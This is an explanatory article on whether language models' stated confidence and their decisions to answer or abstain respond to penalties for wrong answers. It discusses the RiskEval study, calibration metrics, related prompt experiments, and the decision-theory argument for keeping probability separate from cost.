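# Why language models' stated confidence ignores the cost of errors

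## What do stated confidence and an error penalty mean?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, barely change their stated confidence when a prompt sets a large point penalty for wrong answers. Often they also keep answering as before. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) documented this pattern with a test called RiskEval.

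Stated confidence, also called verbal confidence, is the probability of being correct that a model reports, in words or numbers, when asked. An error penalty, written λ (lambda), is the number of points deducted for a wrong answer when a correct answer earns one point and declining to answer earns nothing. Abstention means declining a question that does have an answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". Stated confidence and the error penalty are related because people mostly want a probability in order to decide something. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists the usual decisions: withhold the answer, check it against an outside source, pass the question to a stronger model, or hand it to a human expert. How confident someone must be to accept the answer without taking any of these steps depends on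 how harmful a mistake would be.

### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) shows a model a question with the answer it gave earlier and asks for an integer from 0 (almost no chance of being correct) to 100 (almost certain). The paper's main prompt instead offers ten labelled classes, from "No chance" for probabilities of 0 to 0.1 up to "Almost certain" for those above 0.9. The prompt prints each range beside its label, so a reply of "Highly likely" means a probability of 0.8 to 0.9.

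Ordinary hedging has no such agreed meaning. If a model writes "I am not very sure", somebody has to turn the phrase into a number. Wang and Zhang describe three ways to do it: a table of values that people have assigned to phrases, a mapping learned from a small set of graded answers, or a second model that judges the phrase in context. RiskEval requests a number and uses a fixed table when a model replies in words. Models are sometimes prompted to split their belief over several candidates, such as Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and "none of the above" 0.15, which makes it harder to give every option a high score.

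According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in figures such as "61%". Others later got models to state their confidence in both numbers and phrases by prompting alone.

Log-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a language model assigns to its text, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string under the model. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. Adding the logarithms of the token probabilities gives the logarithm of this score, which is where the name comes from.

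The 0.72 measures how likely the model was to produce that wording, which isn't quite the probability that the answer is right. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" make the same claim but get different scores, and longer answers tend to score lower. One remedy, known as P(True), is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of the token for "yes". This is still log-probability confidence, because the figure comes from token probabilities rather than from what the model writes about itself. Outsiders can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models, so stated confidence is one of the few signals available for those models.

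### How sure is sure enough to answer?

RiskEval puts the scoring rule into the prompt: +1 for a correct answer, −λ for an incorrect one, 0 for abstaining. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being correct. With probability p it earns 1, and with probability 1 − p it loses λ, so on average answering earns

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ + pλ = p(1 + λ) − λ.

Abstaining earns 0 whatever happens. Answering therefore pays at least as well as abstaining when p(1 + λ) − λ is zero or more. Move λ to the other side and divide by 1 + λ:

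p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, the lowest probability of being correct at which answering is no worse than abstaining. At λ = 1, the threshold is one half. At λ = 0, as in an ordinary accuracy test, it is zero because wrong answers lose no points.

At λ = 1, an answer with an 80% chance of being correct is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 points on average, so the model should give it. At λ = 4, the expected gain of 0.8 equals the expected loss of 0.2 × 4, so answering and abstaining score the same on average. At λ = 10, the answer still has an 80% chance of being correct, but it is worth 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2 points on average, so the model should abstain.

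| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold | Average value of answering at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |
| 10 | 90.9% | −1.2 |
| 100 | 99.0% | −19.2 |

At high penalties, the thresholds lie close together near 100%. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 raises the threshold by fifty percentage points, while going from 10 to 100 raises it by about eight. Applying a heavy penalty therefore requires fine distinctions among answers that all look nearly certain, but the usual scales for stating confidence are coarse in that range. On the ten-class scale, every threshold for a penalty above 9 falls inside "Almost certain", so the label can't show whether an answer clears it. Whole percentages also become too coarse at higher penalties. At λ = 100, the threshold is slightly above 99%, so only a stated 100% passes.

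### The same rule in other wordings

Some prompts state a reward for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prefer this version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns t, a number between 0 and 1 stated in the prompt. If abstaining earns 75% credit, answering makes sense when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. They find this version easier to understand because the prompt gives the threshold directly, so the reader doesn't have to calculate it.

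It is the same rule on another scale. Subtract t from all three payoffs and divide each by 1 − t. A correct answer now earns (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). Subtracting a constant from every option and dividing by a positive number can't change which option is best on average, so the stated threshold t matches a penalty of

λ = t / (1 − t), and conversely t = λ / (1 + λ).

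Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, though the formula printed beside it yields 3. It combines the two wordings in one instruction, which tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because mistakes lose t/(1 − t) points.

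The scale does change how large the stakes look. At t = 0.9, an answer with an 80% chance of being correct scores 0.8 on average, against 0.9 for abstaining, so answering loses a tenth of a point. On the penalty scale, with λ = 9, the same choice loses a whole point. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports results on both scales where the choice of scale affects their interpretation. Anyone comparing average scores between papers has to check which scale each one uses.

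C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could refuse to classify an input. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) describes his setup, which assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong classification, 0 to a right one and a fixed amount to a refusal. The best policy is to refuse whenever the expected loss from classifying exceeds the loss from refusing. If the loss from refusing is 0.2, the system should classify only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, which is the λ = 4 row of the table in different units. Kalai and colleagues mention exams that used the same idea, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. These exams deducted marks for wrong answers and explained the penalty in their instructions.

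Chow's rule requires little information when the refusal cost is fixed. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if this cost is 0.2 and the probability of a correct prediction is above 0.8, it doesn't matter whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because the decision is the same. But using the same confidence figures at both λ = 1 and λ = 10 requires them to be accurate at every threshold in between.

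### Judging the number

A set of confidence figures can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence are correct. Calibration applies to a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of the actual values.

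Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Here are three sets of confidence figures it might have given those answers, with the standard measures for each.

| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Graded: 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Inflated: 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

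Expected calibration error measures only calibration. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten of equal width, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. In the inflated set, six answers at 95% are all correct, a gap of 0.05, and four at 85% are all wrong, a gap of 0.85. The result is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Both other sets score zero, including the flat one, whose stated confidence doesn't help someone choose which of the ten answers to discard.

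The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For the flat set it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Each wrong answer at 85% contributes 0.72 before averaging, compared with 0.36 at 60%. The score depends on both calibration and how well the stated probabilities separate correct answers from wrong ones, so the graded set scores better than the flat one even though both are perfectly calibrated.

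The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The graded set has 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer's confidence is higher in 12 pairs, tied in 10 and lower in 2, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Every pair in the flat set ties, so it scores 0.5, no better than chance. The inflated set scores a perfect 1 even though its numbers are badly wrong, because AUROC depends only on their order. Wang and colleagues also use the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which averages the accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones are discarded step by step. This area rises with better ordering but also with accuracy, so a more accurate model can score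 higher even if its confidence is no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

### The number and the decision

A stated penalty could change the confidence a model reports, whether it answers, or both. For the earlier answer with an 80% chance of being correct, a model might report 80% and answer at λ = 1, then report 80% again but abstain at λ = 10. Its stated confidence is cost-insensitive, meaning that it stays the same when the penalty changes, but its decision is cost-responsive, meaning that it shifts towards abstention as the penalty rises. A second model might lower its stated confidence to 50% at λ = 10 and still answer. A third might report 80% and answer at both penalties. Someone who saw only the reported numbers could not tell the first model from the third.

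Moon records the model's decision to answer or decline under the scoring rule and asks for its confidence separately. Moon also describes two checks that a model following a stated threshold must pass, provided that its beliefs about its answers don't change with the threshold. As the threshold rises, coverage (the share of questions the model answers) can't increase, and the model can't answer a question it declined at a lower threshold. Passing both checks doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold, since a model that answers every question at every threshold also passes.

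Averaging stated confidence can mix it with the effect of the penalty. Wang and colleagues compute calibration error over the questions a model answered, which is reasonable because an abstention leaves no answer to grade. But the penalty can change which questions the model answers. If a model with the graded figures above answers all ten questions at λ = 0, its average stated confidence is 60%. If it follows the rule at λ = 1 and declines the five questions where it would have said 40%, the average over its remaining answers rises to 80%, although its confidence on each question hasn't changed.

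## Does stated confidence change when errors are penalised more?

Stated confidence barely changes, at least in the ten models that Wang and colleagues tested with RiskEval. When they raised the penalty for a wrong answer to as much as 100 points, average stated confidence moved by a few percentage points at most, and the models kept answering at about the same rate. Other prompt changes, such as praise or a reworded request, do shift stated confidence, though often by no more than a few percentage points.

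### The RiskEval experiment

Wang and colleagues used three question sets of very different difficulty. GSM8K contains school-level maths word problems. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert questions, most of which the models got wrong. They tested every penalty setting on all of GPQA Diamond and the same 128 questions from each of the other two sets.

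Five of the ten models are commercial: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google. The other five have downloadable weights: Llama-4-Maverick, Gemma-3n-E4B, DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next-Thinking. The two "Thinking" models write out long reasoning before they answer.

The model under test, called the solver, receives each question with the scoring rule and either answers with a confidence figure or writes ABSTAIN. A parser then extracts the decision, the confidence and the final answer from the reply. Finally, a judge compares the answer with the reference answer, using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, when a correct answer could be worded in different ways. The solver is never told whether its answers were right or what the answer threshold is, so it would have to work out that a penalty of 10 calls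 for 90.9% confidence.

The basic prompt describes the model as a "careful expert test-taker", gives the scoring rule, and asks for its best answer with a numeric confidence. Only the value of λ changes from run to run, so differences in tone, format or instructions can't explain a change in confidence between λ = 1 and λ = 100. But every prompt contains a scoring rule, so RiskEval can't show whether confidence would differ without one.

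### Average confidence and calibration

The published tables give each model's average confidence over all penalties and over the high penalties alone (λ of 10 or more).

| Model | HLE, all penalties | HLE, λ ≥ 10 | GPQA, all penalties | GPQA, λ ≥ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.886 | 0.888 | 0.942 | 0.945 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.687 | 0.670 | 0.857 | 0.859 |
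| GPT-5-nano | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.679 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.775 | 0.772 | 0.867 | 0.865 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.858 | 0.847 | 0.907 | 0.892 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.880 | 0.875 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.839 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.941 | 0.916 |

On HLE, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence changed the most, by 0.017. Four models were slightly more confident at high penalties and six were slightly less confident. On GPQA, the largest change was 0.025, for Qwen3-Next-Thinking, and on GSM8K no model's confidence changed by more than 0.003.

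The all-penalty averages include the high-penalty runs, so these differences understate the gap between low and high penalties. GPT-5-mini's results on GSM8K put a limit on the understatement. Its decisions agreed with the answer threshold, given its own stated confidence, 91.1% of the time over all penalties and 71.1% at high ones. Even if every low-penalty decision agreed, the high-penalty runs could make up no more than about 31% of the total, assuming that each penalty counts equally. The gap between low and high penalties is then at most about 1.45 times the difference in the table, or roughly 0.025 for GPT-5-mini on HLE and 0.036 for Qwen3-Next-Thinking on GPQA. A particular pair of penalties, such as 0.1 and 100, could still differ by more.

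Calibration changed almost as little. On HLE, expected calibration error differed by at most 0.020 between the two averages, and the Brier score by at most 0.024. Qwen3-Next-Thinking on GPQA was again an exception. Its area under the accuracy-rejection curve fell from 0.831 over all penalties to 0.760 at high ones. Since that measure depends partly on accuracy, the model's answers may have changed along with its confidence.

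A model's calibration can stay about the same as the penalty for errors rises and still be poor. At high penalties on HLE, GPT-4.1-mini had an average confidence of 0.907 and a calibration error of 0.841, which implies an accuracy of roughly 7%. On GPQA, the calibration error across all penalties was only 0.058 for Gemini-3-Flash and 0.087 for GPT-5-mini. Wang and colleagues describe models that often estimate their own uncertainty well but fail to act on it, which fits these two models on GPQA much better than it fits most of the ten models on HLE.

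Grading errors can make calibration look worse than it is, because a model appears overconfident when the grader wrongly rejects a confident answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), a manual check of 100 trivia questions raised one model's measured accuracy from 0.86 to 0.909 and another's from 0.88 to 0.919. RiskEval used the same judge at every penalty, so such errors would affect its calibration figures at each penalty more than the change between penalties.

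### Models keep answering

Wang and colleagues report that the models answered almost every question, even at penalties where most answers had a negative expected score. The clearest case is GPT-5-nano on GPQA. Its average confidence at high penalties was 0.675, far below the 0.909 needed to justify answering at λ = 10, so by its own estimates it should have declined nearly every question. Its decisions agreed with the threshold on 0.5% of questions.

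However, high agreement doesn't show that a model followed the rule. Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed with the threshold on 64.5% of the same decisions, but its average confidence was 0.965. At λ = 10, a model that confident can answer most questions and agree with the threshold even if the penalty has no effect on its decisions. This is also true on GSM8K, where most models reported confidence close to 100%. RiskEval can reveal a failure to abstain only when stated confidence falls below the threshold.

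Agreement stayed high up to a penalty of about 5 and then dropped abruptly. Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as a shift into unstable behaviour, but a model whose behaviour never changed could produce it too. Suppose a model always answers and reports about 87% confidence. Its decisions agree with the threshold when the penalty λ is 5, because answering then requires 83.3% confidence, but disagree when λ is 10, because answering then requires 90.9%.

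GPT-5-nano seems to have declined roughly a fifth of the questions on HLE at high penalties, so "almost every question" is too strong for at least one model. Its decisions agreed with the threshold 19.2% of the time. Its average confidence was only 0.506, which was low enough that it should have abstained on nearly every question under the threshold, so most of those agreements must have been abstentions. They may not be a response to the penalty, because abstention rates on HLE stayed roughly level as the penalty rose.

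On HLE at high penalties, the ten models scored between −0.52 and −0.86, while a model that declined every question would have scored 0. Wang and colleagues divide these scores by 1 + λ so that they can average over different penalties. Applying the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards would have reduced the losses.

### Telling models to use their confidence

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had failed to realise that their confidence was supposed to guide the decision. They added an instruction to use it when choosing whether to answer, and to write ABSTAIN when "not confident enough". With this instruction, abstention rates followed nearly the same pattern as before, and most of the changes in average confidence and in agreement with the threshold were close to zero.

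Wang and colleagues conclude that unclear instructions weren't the problem and that the models have a deep-seated tendency to answer. The result does show that a reminder isn't enough. But the longer prompt still doesn't specify how confident the model must be to answer, and its request for the model's "best answer" may encourage answering. A model could fail to abstain because it applies the wrong threshold.

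### What the averages could hide

RiskEval is good evidence against a large change in confidence and weaker evidence against a small one. If a model's confidence varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 128 questions has a standard error of about 0.018, as big as the largest difference on HLE. Reusing the same questions at every penalty makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but shifts of one or two percentage points would still be hard to tell from chance.

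Average confidence can also stay the same while confidence on individual questions changes, for example if a model raises it by ten points on half the questions and lowers it by ten on the rest. The calibration measures give limited evidence against such changes. If high penalties had lowered confidence mainly on wrong answers, the Brier score would have improved, but it hardly changed for most models. Changes unrelated to correctness would be harder to detect.

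The solver answers each question again at each penalty, so its stated confidence at λ = 1 and λ = 100 may refer to different answers. It also gives its answer, decision and confidence in a single reply, so it may report a confidence that fits the answer it has already chosen. Asking for its confidence in a fixed answer in a separate step would avoid both problems.

Abstentions can also distort the averages, as in the earlier example of a model that declines its least certain questions. The parser leaves confidence blank when the solver doesn't give a figure, so the averages may omit abstentions, which could hide a real fall in confidence. Any such effect is probably small because abstention rates are nearly constant, but the published averages aren't enough to rule it out.

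Many of the ten models are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, and all date from 2025. Models have become much more capable since then, so the result may not hold for the strongest ones of late 2026. Wang and colleagues also caution that a model may base its decision on an internal estimate that differs from the confidence it reports, in which case the decision could be more sensible than it looks.

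### Wording that does move confidence

Some changes to a prompt do affect stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put short remarks before the questions in eight classification tasks and had three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters report their confidence from 0 to 10. Some remarks praised the model, some criticised its earlier answers, and some were irrelevant, such as "Square circles can run faster than triangles."

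All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence. The average went from 8.43 without a remark to 8.61 after criticism, 8.65 after irrelevant text and 8.81 after praise, and each increase was statistically significant. All three also weakened the correlation between stated confidence and the confidence calculated from the models' log-probabilities. After praise, that correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.13.

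These increases are between 1.8 and 3.8 points on a 100-point scale, about the size of the largest differences in RiskEval. The results therefore don't show that tone has a strong effect on confidence while penalties have none. The remarks raised average confidence in every condition, whereas higher penalties went with slightly higher confidence in some models and slightly lower confidence in others. The two studies also used different models, and neither study tested changes in both tone and penalties on the same model.

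When Zhang and colleagues told the models to report confidence that matched their final-layer probabilities, neither average confidence nor its correlation with those probabilities changed significantly. Example scores in the prompt had more influence. The models tended to report scores from 8 to 10 if the examples included a very high confidence score, and their scores varied less if the examples all had the same score.

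Meyer and colleagues held the answers fixed, which RiskEval did not. They took 99 trivia questions that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had already answered, and asked each model again for its confidence in the same answer. In one new prompt they asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and in the other they asked for the probability of being incorrect, which they subtracted from one. If a model has a settled estimate, the two figures should match.

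| Model | New request | Average change per answer | Answers crossing 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability correct | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Probability incorrect | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability correct | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Probability incorrect | 0.066 | 6.1% |

At a penalty of 4, which corresponds to an 80% threshold, rewording the request would have changed whether 4% to 9% of the answers were acceptable. Some of this may be ordinary variation between replies, especially for Claude Sonnet 5, because Meyer and colleagues couldn't turn off random sampling on the service. They also didn't repeat the original prompt to measure how much the figures vary without rewording. Each model gave fewer than ten wrong answers, too few to establish which wording works best.

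The changes in this table ignore direction, so they aren't comparable with RiskEval's averages, which can stay almost the same when confidence rises on some answers and falls on others. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of a confidence prompt on GPT-4o mini, using PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions. The model's Brier score and calibration error barely changed across the four versions, and changing the scale from 0–1 to 0–20 or 0–100 also made little difference. Summary figures like these and RiskEval's can be stable even if confidence on single questions changes a fair amount.

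Irrelevant context may affect confidence less directly, by changing the reasoning that comes before it. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed long extracts from Shakespeare before GPQA Diamond questions. Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning shrank from 12,364 tokens to 6,939, and its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.1%. In a closer study of Qwen3-32B on maths problems, most of the shortening came after the model had reached a first answer, when it would normally double-check. A model that checks less has less evidence about whether its answer is right. RiskEval avoids this complication because its prompts stay the same length.

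### Mentioning points and raising the penalty

I-CALM also compares prompts with and without a scoring rule, which RiskEval does not. The full method's prompt includes a request for confidence, payoffs for correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and five principles about honesty and evidence. If the model replies "I don't know", it must still give a best guess and its confidence in that guess, so abstentions have confidence figures too.

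Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, removing one part of the method at a time. When they removed the payoffs, calibration error over all questions rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.24. Their other results let us separate the effect of announcing points from the effect of the penalty's size. None of the following prompts includes the five principles.

| Payoffs in the prompt | Calibration error | Brier score |
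|---|---|---|
| None | 0.172 | 0.218 |
| +1 correct, 0 wrong | 0.133 | 0.197 |
| +1 correct, −1 wrong | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| +1 correct, 0 wrong, +0.4 "I don't know" | 0.144 | 0.206 |
| +1 correct, −1 wrong, +0.4 "I don't know" | 0.121 | 0.193 |

Calibration was clearly better when the prompt offered a point for correct answers, even with no penalty for errors. Adding a penalty of 1 to that prompt changed almost nothing. The penalty had a somewhat larger effect when the prompt also rewarded "I don't know", and a larger one still when the prompt included the principles as well, with calibration error falling from 0.156 to 0.104. In eight of nine such pairs of prompts, calibration error was lower with the penalty.

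Some of these differences may be noise. Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the best decision, but when Zong and colleagues multiplied the +1 and −1 payoffs by 100, calibration error rose from 0.131 to 0.164. That rise is nearly as large as the improvement from adding a point for correct answers. The difference between prompts with and without payoffs is still fairly consistent. Calibration error was about 0.17 for both prompts without payoffs and ranged from 0.096 to 0.164 for the 27 combinations with payoffs.

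Calibration error can fall because stated confidence drops or because accuracy rises, so better calibration doesn't show that the model became less confident. Zong and colleagues plot the distribution of confidence under each scheme but don't tabulate its average. In their plots, the best guesses that follow "I don't know" cluster around 30% confidence, and most of them are wrong. The payoffs may therefore improve calibration by leading the model to write "I don't know" more often and then give its guess a suitably low confidence. The experiment can't separate this effect of the decision on stated confidence from a direct effect of the payoffs.

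The improvement didn't extend to every model. GPT-4o mini's calibration error was 0.38 without payoffs, and 0.386 and 0.380 under the first two payoff schemes in the table. Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse with payoffs, with an error of 0.563 under the last scheme compared with 0.533 without any. It is also unclear how closely the GPT-5 mini results can be compared with RiskEval's, because I-CALM's appendix gives the model's identifier as "gpt-5.5". These calibration comparisons raise the penalty only from 0 to 1, which moves the answer threshold from zero to 50% when abstaining earns nothing. They don't test the heavy penalties at which RiskEval's models lost most of their points.

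## Should a stated probability depend on the cost of being wrong?

Wang and colleagues give two different answers to this question in their RiskEval paper. In the abstract, they write that models are "neither cost-aware when articulating their verbal confidence" nor strategic about abstaining, and they present both as failures. In an appendix, they call it "a desirable property" that stated confidence doesn't change with the cost of errors, because this suggests that incentives haven't corrupted the model's estimate.

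The appendix is closer to the standard view in decision theory, but it draws too strong a conclusion from stated confidence that stays the same when the penalty changes. A model that reported 95% for every answer would show the same pattern, and its estimates would be useless.

### Keeping probability and cost apart

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, treats probabilities and costs as separate inputs. Each possible outcome has a probability and a utility, a number for how good or bad it would be. A rational person multiplies the two for each outcome, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total.

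*Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009) gives the example of a man deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of −10 whatever the weather, getting wet −100, and staying dry without it 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × −100 = −30, so he should carry it.

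Suppose the chance of rain is 8%. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth −8, which is better than the −10 for carrying it. But if the forecaster hates getting wet and announces 15% to be safe, the man calculates −15 for leaving the umbrella and carries it. The unpleasantness of rain has counted twice, once in the forecast and once in the man's own utilities, and he makes a worse choice by his own standards. As Harris notes, the psychologist Ward Edwards pointed out in 1962 that the theory's mathematics doesn't strictly require probability and utility to be independent, but that the theory is hard to apply to real decisions if they aren't.

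The same unadjusted probability can also be useful to people for whom an error would have different consequences. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct is good enough for a pub quiz but too risky for a drug dose. Someone who knows the 80% can apply their own threshold, whereas a figure lowered to suit drug doses would mislead the quiz player. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about weather warnings, whose recipients differ in how readily they take action.

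Forecasters also face losses, such as embarrassment after a false alarm. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* cautions that they may adjust their warnings to limit their own losses unless someone specifies the users' losses. A reader who receives only the adjusted warning can't tell whose losses influenced it.

### Why higher stakes don't change the best report

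A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability reports under which reporting one's true probability earns the best expected score. The Brier score is an example. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports r. Its squared error is (1 − r)² if the answer is correct and r² if it is wrong, so on average the error is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

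The report doesn't affect the last term, and (r − p)² is smallest when r = p, so the model does best by reporting its true probability. If p is 0.8, the expected error is 0.16 for a report of 80%, 0.20 for 100% and 0.25 for 50%.

Multiplying the score by a positive stake k gives k(r − p)² + kp(1 − p), which is still smallest at r = p. With a stake of 100, the three expected errors become 16, 20 and 25. A false report of 50% then adds 9 points to the expected error instead of 0.09. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the reason to be accurate, but they give no reason to report a lower number.

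The same holds if the model's estimate of p is uncertain. If it gives equal weight to 0.7 and 0.9, its best report is the average, 0.8, whatever the stakes.

RiskEval deducts λ points for a wrong answer, whether the model gave it 60% or 99% confidence. The penalty therefore gives the model no reason to lower its stated confidence. It gives the model a reason to make that confidence accurate only if the model uses it to decide whether to answer.

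### Putting the cost into the number

The best report does change if the penalty multiplies only one side of the score. Suppose that confidence in a wrong answer is λ times as costly as the same degree of doubt about a correct one. The expected loss is then p(1 − r)² + λ(1 − p)r², and the report that minimises it is

r = p / (p + λ(1 − p)).

This rule is not proper unless λ is 1, because its best report differs from p. Here is what it would do to an answer with an 80% chance of being correct:

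| Penalty λ | Answer threshold | True probability | Cost-adjusted report | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 80% | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 80% | 57% | Answer |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 50% | Either |
| 10 | 90.9% | 80% | 29% | Abstain |
| 100 | 99.0% | 80% | 4% | Abstain |

The adjusted report is at least 50% when p ≥ λ(1 − p), which rearranges to p ≥ λ/(1 + λ), the answer threshold. So a reader who accepts all answers whose adjusted report is at least 50% makes the same choices as one who compares the true probability with the threshold for each penalty.

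Cost-dependent numbers can support good decisions if everyone knows they already include the penalty, but they are no longer probabilities of being correct. At λ = 10, answers reported at 29% would be right 80% of the time. Anyone checking the reports against accuracy would first have to undo the adjustment.

Mixing the two systems leads to mistakes. At λ = 3, a reader who compares the adjusted 57% with the 75% threshold counts the penalty twice and rejects an answer worth +0.2 points on average. At λ = 10, a reader who sees the true 80% and accepts any answer above 50% ignores the penalty and loses 1.2 points on average.

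### Statements that other people rely on

One argument for letting stated confidence depend on the consequences of being wrong is that people can be helped or harmed by a confident statement. Zong and colleagues imagine an accident victim asking friends how long they have to file a claim. A friend whose legal knowledge comes from television should say "I don't know". A friend who recently filed a claim in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the victim can't afford a lawyer. A corporate lawyer may break professional rules by answering outside their field. Whether a friend should answer depends on what they know, what happens if they are wrong, and what standards apply to stating something as fact.

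Under the philosopher Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, which Zong and colleagues cite, people should assert only what they know. The norm doesn't mention the cost of being wrong, but on some accounts of knowledge, whether someone knows something depends partly on what they would lose if they were wrong.

Jason Stanley argues in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) that whether someone knows something can depend on what is at stake. In one of his examples, Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If it hardly matters when she deposits her pay, she knows that the bank will be open this Saturday. If a large bill is due and her account is nearly empty, the same memory isn't enough for her to know that. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reach a similar view in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009). They hold that people who know something can rely on it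 when deciding what to do, so if the risk of error makes it unreasonable for Hannah to rely on the bank being open, she doesn't know that it will be.

Combined with Williamson's norm, these accounts imply that high stakes can make an unqualified assertion improper. Hannah shouldn't simply say "the bank is open tomorrow" when paying her bill depends on it. By the same reasoning, a model that is 95% sure of an answer could state it without qualification at λ = 1 but not at λ = 100.

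However, the argument doesn't apply to the 95% probability itself. In the bank example, Hannah's evidence stays the same and only what she could lose changes. If her memory justifies 95% confidence when little is at stake, it also justifies 95% when the bill is due. Higher stakes affect whether 95% is enough for an unqualified statement, so they are a reason to raise the answer threshold rather than lower the probability.

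Stakes can still affect a numerical report in other ways. "95%" is also an assertion, and Hannah may not have good enough grounds to give such an exact figure when a lot depends on it. She could give a range, decline to give a number, or phone the bank. The call would give her new evidence, which should change her probability. On average, a well-calibrated person who checks before choosing an answer ends up at least as confident in it as they would have been without checking, because they can switch to a better answer. So if a heavy penalty led a model to reason for longer, its stated confidence might rise.

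Hedges such as "slight chance" can reflect the consequences of being wrong more easily than numbers can, because they have no fixed numerical meaning. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that people's interpretations of such phrases depended on how severe and how common the event seemed. In one of their experiments, which Patt and Schrag (2003) describe in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, participants estimated what probability a doctor meant by the same phrase when talking about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer.

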